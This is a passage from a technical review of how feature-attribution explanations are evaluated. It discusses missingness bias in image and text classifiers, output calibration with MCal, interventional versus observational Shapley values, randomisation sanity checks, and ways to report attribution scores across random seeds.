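Edited text was much more familiar to the instruction-trained model than any other replacement was. The figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to believe. About 1 per cent of the original sentences count as OOD by construction, so the figures would mean that masked sentences are *more* ordinary than real ones. The measure probably has little power to detect OOD text for that model.

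On SST-2, the smallest editor had to rewrite an average of 33.5 per cent of the tokens before the fine-tuned model changed its label, starting with those that a simple gradient method ranked highest. The average was 44.6 per cent with random rankings and 45.7 per cent with Integrated Gradients. On news articles with four topics, no method did much better than chance.

The test explains the original model, but its score also depends on the editor. An editor given a target label removes the old evidence and also adds evidence for that label. If "film" is masked in a positive review, the editor could replace it with "disaster", which would make "film" look important. Cai and colleagues raise a similar objection to generated replacements, that researchers lose precise control over what they changed. However, the three editors gave similar figures, so the choice among them mattered little here.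 The broader choice of replacement still matters on newer models, as Basu and Chakraborty's 2026 results for Llama 3.2 showed.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term missingness bias for a systematic skew in predictions caused by how researchers remove features. They blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and classified the altered images with a ResNet-50. When half of each photograph was missing, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, so lost evidence can't be the main reason for the changes.

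A photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword, as Jain and colleagues remark. If the network learned from its training images that such grids mean "crossword puzzle", this response comes from the data, not from the prior or the seed. It would still mislead people who want to know how the network uses the rest of the photograph. Missingness bias is therefore a different problem from the influence of the prior and seed, and correcting one may not correct the other.

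The bias badly affected LIME. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the ResNet with eight different filler colours and compared the top patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones would.

A vision transformer needs no filler for the removed parts of an image, because it treats each patch of the image as a token and researchers can leave tokens out. Jain and colleagues found that, with tokens left out, a small transformer kept its predictions spread evenly over the classes. When a prediction changed, it usually moved to a related class. The transformer's LIME explanations were the same for every filler colour, but only because this method does not use one. Training on images with half the patches missing made the ResNet much more stable and hardly changed the transformer.

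They also removed the patches that different explanations ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. For the ResNet, its own LIME explanations did about as well as random ones. For the transformer, its own explanations worked best, followed by those of an identical transformer trained from another seed. The second transformer's explanations were evidently less accurate for the first, so the seed still mattered when tokens were dropped, as it should if the two networks rely on different patches.

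In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the method of removal can affect a comparison between explanation methods. They trained a transformer to label breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They then deleted patches from most to least important and averaged the model's confidence across the deletions, so a lower score means a better explanation. In three versions of the test they filled the deleted patches with a fixed brightness, and in the fourth they blocked the transformer's attention to those patches.

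| Explanation method | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The best method beat random deletion by only 0.009 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention blocked. Nearly all of this difference comes from the random-deletion score, because black patches destroyed the model's confidence wherever they were placed. The value used for "black" was far outside the range of the scans, which probably made this worse.

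Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fixed-brightness fillers make explanation methods look similar to random deletion. Their figures support this only for black, since Grad-CAM clearly leads with the other two fillers. They prefer blocked attention, and its wide separation between methods is a good sign, although the correct scores are unknown. The classifier was also weak, with 57 per cent accuracy on 116 test scans, and they caution that the rankings may not hold for stronger models.

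### Calibrating the outputs of a frozen model

If a classifier leans towards one class whenever parts of the input are missing, correcting its outputs may be enough. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) do this with a method called MCal in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly found a tumour in a complete brain scan but called the scan healthy when regions other than the tumour were masked.

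They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on altered inputs. If $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and $q_c$ the share of altered ones, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model labels half of the complete scans "healthy" and 80 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.19.

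MCal leaves the network frozen and works on its logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. It replaces the logits *z* with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where *W* is a matrix and *b* a list of offsets. With *m* classes there are $m^2 + m$ numbers to fit, which is 20 for the four classes of brain scan. MCal chooses them so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the class that the frozen network predicts for the complete input. The fit took seconds. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate calibrator for each share of missing features, because the bias grows or shrinks with that share.

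The loss is convex in *W* and *b*, since cross-entropy is convex in the logits and the corrected logits are a linear function of *W* and *b*. Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum, so gradient descent doesn't get stuck in a poor solution, and the calibrator's random initialization should make no practical difference.

Sridhar and colleagues compared MCal with five alternatives, including retraining and built-in support for missing features, on eight medical data sets. They used a vision transformer for images, Llama 3.1 for multiple-choice questions and XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees, for tables. "Retrained" models had been fine-tuned on inputs from which each feature was missing with probability one half, much as in counterfactual training. "Built-in" means blocked attention in the transformers and XGBoost's own handling of missing values. The table gives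 the bias for these two alternatives, MCal and the uncorrected model, so lower is better:

| Data set | Uncorrected | Retrained | Built-in | MCal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain MRI (images) | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (images) | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (images) | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
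| MedMCQA (text) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (tables) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (tables) | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (tables) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had a lower bias than retraining on seven of the eight data sets, but retraining did eleven times better on the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs, and that the usual argument for retraining, which takes a lot of compute, is weaker than researchers had assumed.

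The comparison favours MCal in one respect, because it set several calibrators, each fitted to one share of missing features, against a single retrained model that had to handle every share. Sridhar and colleagues report in their appendix that a single calibrator typically did worse than retraining. Retraining hardly reduced the bias on the two text data sets, but this may reflect how they trained Llama more than what such training can achieve. Hase and colleagues had found large gains in accuracy when they trained BERT on masked text.

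The built-in results also seem to contradict Jain and colleagues, since blocked attention reduced the bias only a little on two of the image data sets and raised it on the brain scans. The tasks are different, though. If the mask covers a tumour, the visible part of the scan may well look healthy, and a sensible model would then predict that it is healthy. This can't fully explain the skew, because Sridhar and colleagues found that it persisted when they avoided the central patches most likely to contain the tumour.

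### What the bias measure leaves out

The divergence depends only on how often the model predicts each class, so errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model might label 50 positive and 50 negative reviews all correctly when they are complete and all wrongly when they are masked. It predicts each class 50 times in both cases, so the bias is zero.

A model can also have a high bias because it predicts well. In the sentiment dictionary where 60 per cent of the words are positive, the ideal model gives a lone MASK a 0.60 probability of being positive. It therefore always predicts "positive", and no better prediction exists. The share of positive predictions rises from 60 to 100 per cent, so the bias is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, more than twice that of any uncorrected model in the table.

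Standard calibration methods were partly bound to fail on this measure. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the logits by the same positive number, which changes the model's confidence but never its predicted class. On the tabular data sets, it left the bias unchanged from that of the uncorrected model. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* deals with confidence instead. It shows that models give unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that explanation methods use, and proves that this harms the explanations. Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness are differences in confidence, so this kind of error matters for them at least as much as a skew in the predicted classes.

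Accuracy is better evidence for MCal than the divergence. Sridhar and colleagues report that calibration improved accuracy at every level of masking and left accuracy on complete inputs about the same. Evening out the class shares at random would not have produced this result. The logits evidently still held usable information about the remaining features, which is the most convincing support for calling the bias superficial.

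They also report that LIME and SHAP explanations had better Sufficiency after calibration, in a test on the brain scans with a single calibrator. This test compares two models, the original classifier and the classifier with a new output layer, so it has the same problems as any comparison between models. MCal is designed to restore the original prediction when features are missing, and that alone tends to improve Sufficiency, perhaps even for random explanations.

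Comprehensiveness fell as well. Sridhar and colleagues call it sensitivity and treat a lower value as a gain in robustness, but by the usual interpretation the explanations got worse. One would expect both changes from a model whose prediction stays the same whichever features are missing.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how far such scores can move when only the responses to altered inputs change. In one experiment, a program wrapped around a film-review classifier detects whether the input is a complete review, an explanation alone, or a review without its explanation. It returns the original prediction for complete reviews and whatever confidence improves the score for the other inputs. The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4, while Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random ones. MCal does not aim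 to raise these scores, but the experiment is a reason not to treat a better score after an output correction as evidence of better explanations.

Explanations produced after calibration describe the corrected model, which is harmless if people also use that model for their decisions. If they keep the original, the explanation describes a slightly different classifier with the same internal layers. In the Steerling-8B paper, Madsen and colleagues made training on altered inputs a condition of faithfulness, and MCal meets that condition only in its output layer. Their definition also requires importance scores to predict the measured effects of removing features, within a stated tolerance, which calibration does not guarantee.

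### Calibration and the random seed

Convexity removes the influence of the calibrator's own seed. The frozen network's seed could still matter, but Sridhar and colleagues report no comparison between networks trained from different seeds. The logistic model of film reviews shows when correcting the outputs could help.

In that model, two runs differed only in their MASK weights (+1.5 and −1.5), so masking nineteen words of a twenty-word review added 28.5 to the sum in one run and subtracted 28.5 in the other. If all reviews are twenty words long, a calibrator for this level of masking can subtract the 28.5 in one run and add it back in the other, so that both runs give the same probability for every fragment. The bias is superficial in this case, and MCal would remove the seed's influence completely.

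Reviews of different lengths already cause trouble for MCal, because it chooses its calibrator by the share of words missing, while the error depends on the number missing. With half the words masked, the masks add 15 to the sum for a twenty-word review and 150 for a two-hundred-word review, so no single offset corrects both.

Calibration is harder when the effect of a gap depends on the words around it. Suppose that in one run a gap after "not" adds 3 to the sum and a gap after "very" subtracts 3, and that the other run has the reverse. If both kinds of gap are equally common, the effects cancel on average, and the measured bias can be close to zero in both runs. But if a fragment's visible words are neutral and its only gap comes after "not", the first run labels it positive with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.05. The calibrator receives only the sum, so it can't separate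 the gap's contribution from that of the words. Dividing every sum by three would bring the two probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, but it would weaken the evidence from real words just as much.

In a model with a single output, a correction of this kind with a positive slope never changes the order of fragments that have the same share of words missing. A search for the best fragment of a given size therefore returns the same words before and after calibration, and two seeds that led to different words still do. With several classes, the calibrator can mix the logits and change the order. But any two fragments with the same logits still get the same corrected output, even if one fragment's logits came from its words and the other's came from the gaps left by missing words.

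## Whether explanation metrics should reflect what a model learned from data

Hase and colleagues prefer CT models because they want explanations to reflect what a model learned. Others hold that a trained model is a function and that an explanation should describe that function as it is, including how it responds to inputs unlike its training data. On this view, a score's dependence on the random seed is not a flaw, because the model also depends on the seed.

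Hase and colleagues justify their preference by what a typical reader expects, though they add in a footnote that different groups may interpret the explanations differently. Usefulness is a better reason for their position, because developers could correct wrong expectations with a caption. The caption could explain that a word's score is the fall in confidence when a MASK token replaces it, and that the fall partly depends on the seed. A rejected loan applicant who read this would not be misled, but would still have little use for a number that another seed would have changed.

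Their criterion is also unclear in borderline cases. They accept the training algorithm as a proper influence on explanations but reject regularisation settings, although a regularisation penalty is part of the algorithm.

### Two features that always agree

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that explanations should describe the function the model computes. Shapley values, the calculation from game theory behind SHAP, require the model's average output when only some features are known. The observational version averages over data points that share the known values. The interventional version fixes the known features and draws the others from their usual distribution, even if this produces combinations that never occur in the data. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

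Janzing and colleagues give an example with two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. Its average output is 0.5 and its output for the input (1, 1) is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the features.

A Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds to the expected output across every order in which the features could become known. In the observational version, a second feature of 1 means the first is 1 too, so learning the second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The second feature therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes last, for an average of 0.25. In the interventional version, fixing the second feature at 1 while the first varies leaves the average output at 0.5. The second feature adds nothing in either order, so it scores 0 and the first scores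 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues reject the observational result because it assigns importance to a feature that the function does not use. They distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Even if the two properties never differ in the world, someone can enter different numbers for them, and the output will depend only on the first.

Other models could fit the same data equally well. The last three rows of this table extend the example to such models, again for the input (1, 1):

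| Model | Interventional scores | Observational scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₁ | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| *x*₂ | 0, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 6*x*₁ − 5*x*₂ | 3.00, −2.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The observational scores are the same for all four models because the calculation never uses the outputs for (1, 0) or (0, 1). Two training runs that agree on every ordinary input get the same observational scores, whatever their seeds. The interventional scores use those impossible inputs, where the outputs can still depend on the initial weights after gradient descent. The last model is an exaggerated case, but its scores of 3.00 and −2.50 correctly describe how its output responds to each number.

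An ideal CT model satisfies both sides in this example. When one feature is masked, it predicts from the other, so its masking scores match the observational ones. The masking scores also describe the function correctly, because the model uses the second feature when the first is missing.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models. They took the correct score to be a feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the mean, and the interventional scores came closer to it. But for a linear model that formula is the interventional score, so the experiment can't show which version people should want.

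### Loans, genes and unusual inputs

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. They call interventional scores "true to the model" and observational scores "true to the data", and for each they give an example where it is preferable.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. For this kind of model the result follows from arithmetic, because the interventional score equals the change in log odds when a feature moves to its mean. Still, it shows why an applicant who wants a different decision needs scores that are true to the model, because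 changing a feature the model ignores won't help.

For the second, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, whose penalty sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational scores found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ones did. A biologist who wants to know which genes matter in patients has little reason to care which of several correlated genes one model happened to keep.

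Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso penalty with Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, and the interventional scores identified more of the true genes. Fitting the new model took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation had taken six hours. This result complicates the position of Hase and colleagues, who don't want the model prior to influence explanations. The penalty is part of that prior, and choosing it well brought the explanation closer to the truth about the data.

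Observational scores can also be nonzero for a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it also received a score because it correlates with the features in the model. They see this as useful for detecting bias, since a model without access to a sensitive attribute may still rely on it indirectly. Both versions remain in use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, compares them on four prediction tasks with US census data.

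Hase and colleagues want to explain a particular model, so a word that the model ignores should get no credit, however well the word predicts the label. But they also don't want the score to depend on responses that the model did not learn from data.

Those unlearned responses matter to anyone auditing a model that will receive unusual inputs. Suppose two temperature sensors in a factory have always given the same reading, and a safety model uses only the first. If the second breaks, the model's output doesn't change, but if the first breaks, the model may miss an emergency. This difference shows up in interventional scores but not in observational ones. An engineer asking why the model raised an alarm yesterday, when both sensors worked, may only need to know that the temperature was high.

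A removal test can be true to the model without being useful to an auditor. A content filter will receive misspelt, shortened and garbled posts, but hardly any with MASK tokens in place of words. An auditor would learn more by testing the unusual inputs that the filter is likely to receive. The filter's response can also differ greatly between MASK and other fillers, and each response is equally a fact about the model. If confidence falls by 40 points when MASK replaces a word, an auditor can report that fall, but it doesn't by itself show that the word contributed 40 points to the decision.

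### Explaining one model by training another

Hase and colleagues criticise EVAL-X because a separate evaluator may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier that made the decision. The same objection applies to a CT model trained only to explain a standard model.

In the gene experiment, the Elastic Net model gave a better account of which genes affected the drug response, but nobody could use it to find out which genes the Lasso model had relied on. The two models had different weights because their penalties treat correlated genes differently. Similarly, a CT model might use three words of a review where the standard model uses one. The CT model's explanation would then be a poor guide to the standard model's decision, even if both models gave the same label.

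A developer could partly test whether an explanation carries over from one model to the other. Both models learned from complete texts, so the developer could replace a word with a natural alternative, such as "delightful" with "dull", and compare how each model's confidence changes. Close agreement over many such edits would be some evidence that the models use the words similarly. But to explain why it refused a loan, a bank has to examine the model it used for that decision.

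### The data-randomisation test

One way to find out whether explanations depend on what a model learned is to change what there is to learn. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this for explanations of image classifiers:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that the images no longer predict their labels.
2. Train a network on the shuffled data until it labels more than 95 per cent of the training images "correctly". It can do this only by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing.
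3. Explain the predictions of this network and of one trained on the true labels, using the same test images.
4. Compare the two sets of explanations. If they are nearly the same, the explanation method is insensitive to the relation between images and labels.

They compare such a method to one whose explanations of medical scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random. Those explanations could not have shown anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

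Adebayo and colleagues used two data sets of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Shuffling the labels substantially changed the explanations from vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation changed too, but it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, which a person could easily take for a sensible explanation. With Integrated Gradients, many scores changed sign, but the outline of the digit stayed visible, partly because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which is zero in the background.

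The test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and counts low similarity between the two sets of explanations as good.

However, low similarity is weak evidence without a comparison between seeds, because two networks trained on the true labels from different seeds also get different explanations. In the text experiments of Zafar and colleagues, explanations from Integrated Gradients overlapped only slightly more between two trained models than between a trained and an untrained one. A change in explanations after shuffling the labels should therefore be attributed to learning only if it is clearly larger than the change from a new seed.

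High similarity is not conclusive either. Each image contains only a digit, so a network that memorises random labels also has to use the digit. A faithful explanation could therefore mark the same pixels for both networks.

### Disputes over randomised weights

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised this last objection against a companion test, also by Adebayo and colleagues, that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. Guided backpropagation had failed that test because its explanations hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld suspected that the images were the cause, so they built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted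 both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. Vanilla gradients also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test also gives noise a good score, because two maps of random numbers are uncorrelated and therefore different enough to pass. Shuffled-label tests that use the same similarity measures have this weakness too.

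The other problem arises when researchers randomise only the top layers. If the lower layers discard a feature, the layers above cannot recover it, whatever their weights, so a faithful explanation must show that feature as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of an image classifier and found that areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. Zafar and colleagues' untrained text classifiers have the same problem because they kept the trained models' encoders.

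The randomisation test and removal tests can also rank methods in opposite orders. Guided backpropagation did worse than vanilla gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues randomised the model's weights, but much better when they replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy. Neither test is a neutral standard for judging the other because, as they point out, randomising weights produces an implausible model and blurring parts of an image produces an implausible image.

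In response to such criticism, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes. One averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other checks whether explanations become more complex after full randomisation, instead of using similarity measures.

In two papers from 2026, how much explanations appeared to change after randomisation depended heavily on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier's built-in maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's explanations from before and after the last three layers were randomised had a rank correlation of about 1.00, but a measure of visual structure gave between 0.45 and 0.56.

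*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that the correlation between explanations fell from one to zero when random values replaced part of a trained model. This drop shows that the explanations depend on the model's weights. The paper concludes that they depend on what the model learned, but the weights come from the seed and the prior as well as the data, and this test can't separate these influences. The paper has better evidence that its explanations describe the function the model computes, because their terms add up to the model's output, apart from rounding errors, on all 5,794 test images of birds.

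### Training support as a condition of faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues combine the two views in their 2026 definition of faithfulness. Its first condition, agreement, concerns the function as it stands. If $\widehat{\Delta}$ is the change in output that an explanation predicts for some alteration of the input and $\Delta$ is the change that actually occurs, then

$$|\Delta - \widehat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

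for a stated tolerance $\xi$. Their second condition, validity, requires that training covered this kind of alteration.

Agreement with the model is enough if the goal is only to describe its function. An explanation that correctly predicts that masking a word lowers the output by 2 is right about the model, even if the model never trained on masks. Validity adds a reason to interpret the drop as the effect of losing the word. It also makes faithfulness depend on both the explanation and the model's training history, so the same explanation could be faithful to one model but not to another that computes the same function.

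The language model Steerling-8B, which learns by restoring masked tokens, meets the validity condition for masked text. Training splits each text into blocks and masks tokens at random, at a rate drawn separately for each block. MASK therefore comes to represent a position the model has no information about. Madsen and colleagues contrast this with ordinary next-word models, which have no trained placeholder for a missing word.

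They score input tokens using Integrated Gradients with MASK as the baseline. Strictly, only the two ends of the path from MASK to the real token are states the model was trained on, though they describe the whole path that way. The points in between blend MASK with the token, which never happens in training. These blends may still be closer to the training inputs than the points on a path from an all-zero baseline. Replacing one token with MASK and measuring the change directly would avoid them.

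Integrated Gradients also doesn't guarantee that a single token's score matches the drop when MASK replaces only that token, because it fixes only the total of the scores. The four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues track as their models grow all concern concepts, not input tokens.

Steerling-8B is designed to calculate its output as a sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder, so removing one contribution changes the output by exactly that amount.

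Madsen and colleagues recognise that equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations, so they use the same baseline and list of concepts for every training run. This makes the runs' explanations comparable, but the explanations can still differ, because two models can rely on different words even when they share a baseline.

### Options for reporting scores

Researchers who can't choose between the two views could report a score for each. The logistic sentiment model makes it possible to compare this with two other proposals, subtracting the score of an untrained model and averaging over seeds. In that model, the seed gave MASK an initial weight of +1.5 or −1.5, and both runs predicted "positive" for "delightful" with probability 0.90. Suppose the bias and the word's own weight were zero before training, so that the untrained model predicted 0.50 for the word. Suppose also that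 60 per cent of the words in the dictionary are positive. The importance of "delightful" in the two runs is then:

| Score | Without weight decay | After 5,000 steps of weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 0.08, 0.72 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Standard model minus its untrained version | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.72, 0.08 |
| Average of the two standard models | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| CT model | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |

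Researchers could report both kinds of score. For the first run without weight decay, they would report 0.08 for the model as it stands and 0.30 as the reference. The difference of 0.22 shows how far the model's response to MASK lies from the base rate of 0.60. An auditor could investigate that difference, while someone interested in the evidence for the label could use the reference. The reference has to come from a CT model or a separate evaluator, which may use words differently from the original model. Researchers would also have to state how they obtained both scores. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind such scores.

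**Subtracting an untrained baseline.** Domingos's formula has a separate term for the untrained output, which makes subtracting it attractive. Without weight decay, the subtraction makes the two runs agree, but only because the MASK prediction never changed during training and cancels out. The remaining 0.90 − 0.50 is the confidence that training added on the complete input, and it doesn't measure the effect of removing the word.

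With weight decay, subtracting the untrained score reintroduces a seed effect that training had removed. Both trained models score 0.40, but their untrained versions score −0.32 and 0.32, so the corrected scores are 0.72 and 0.08. Reporting the untrained score alongside the trained one is more useful than subtracting it. SHAP scored about equally well on Zafar and colleagues' trained and untrained classifiers, so subtraction would have left almost zero and hidden that the explanations were quite different.

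Averaging over seeds gives a score of 0.40, which no longer depends on either seed but still depends on the prior. It compares the word with a MASK prediction of 0.50, the midpoint of the two initial settings, rather than with the base rate of 0.60. The average also describes neither model. Reporting the spread next to it would at least show how much the score depends on the seed.

The average score does describe a model that people use in one case, when developers deploy a combined model that averages the individual models' predictions. Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness are differences between probabilities, so for a fixed explanation and class, the combined model's score equals the average of the individual models' scores. Developers can therefore report the average as true to the combined model. Training many large language models from scratch for this purpose would be very expensive.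 Fine-tuning one pretrained model from several seeds costs much less, but every copy then shares the same pretraining, and averaging can't remove its influence.
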